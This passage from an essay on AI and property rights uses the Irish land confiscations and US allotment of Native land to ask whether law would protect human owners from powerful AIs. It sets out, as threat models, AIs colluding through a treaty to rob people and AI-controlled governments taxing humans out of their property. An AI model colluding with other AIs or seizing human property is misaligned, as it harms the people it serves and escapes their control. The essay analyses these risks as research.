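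Yet people have also lost land under a legal system they shared with those who took it. In 1641 Catholics owned about three-fifths of the land in Ireland. Many were of English descent, held their estates under English common law and had the same king as the Protestants. By 1703 Catholics owned about a seventh. The English Parliament justified the largest confiscations as punishment for a rebellion, but it also took land from Catholics who had not rebelled but could not prove that they had supported Parliament. In 1642 it had borrowed from English investors by promising them Irish land it had not yet taken. In the 1650s its officials recorded who had owned each estate, and surveyors mapped the confiscated land so that the government could hand it out, which shows that property records can help a government take land as well as protect its owners.

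Bringing people into the legal order can even make their land easier to take. From 1887 the United States broke up many reservations into private plots, and after 1898 it did the same to the land the Cherokees had received in the west. Individual owners had deeds like everyone else's, which meant they could sell their land or lose it through debt or unpaid property tax. The government sold much of the remaining land as surplus, and by 1934 Native landholdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to about 48 million.

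### Who would enforce it

Salib and Goldstein expect property and contract rights to do little good once AIs have nothing to gain from trading with people. Grace's account leads to a similar worry, because it implies that a property title holds only while those with most of the power support it. The Cherokees had a Supreme Court ruling in their favor, but Georgia wanted their land and President Jackson did not want to stop the state.

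Humans now supply the judges, police and soldiers who enforce property law. If AIs take over most of that work, human owners will depend on them to act against other AIs. They might do so for the reason Assadi gives, if they were numerous, unequal and unsure of each other's plans. They would have less reason to if they could make the kind of bargain *AI 2027* describes, because two AIs with a reliable treaty could rob people without either fearing it would be next. Assadi doubts such a treaty would be reliable, because either side might hide a flaw in the AI they built together to enforce it.

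AIs with enough political influence might not have to break the law to take human property. Salib and Goldstein point out that a human government could tax AIs so heavily that their property rights meant almost nothing. A government that answered to AIs could do the same to humans, for example with a land tax that only the most productive owners could afford.
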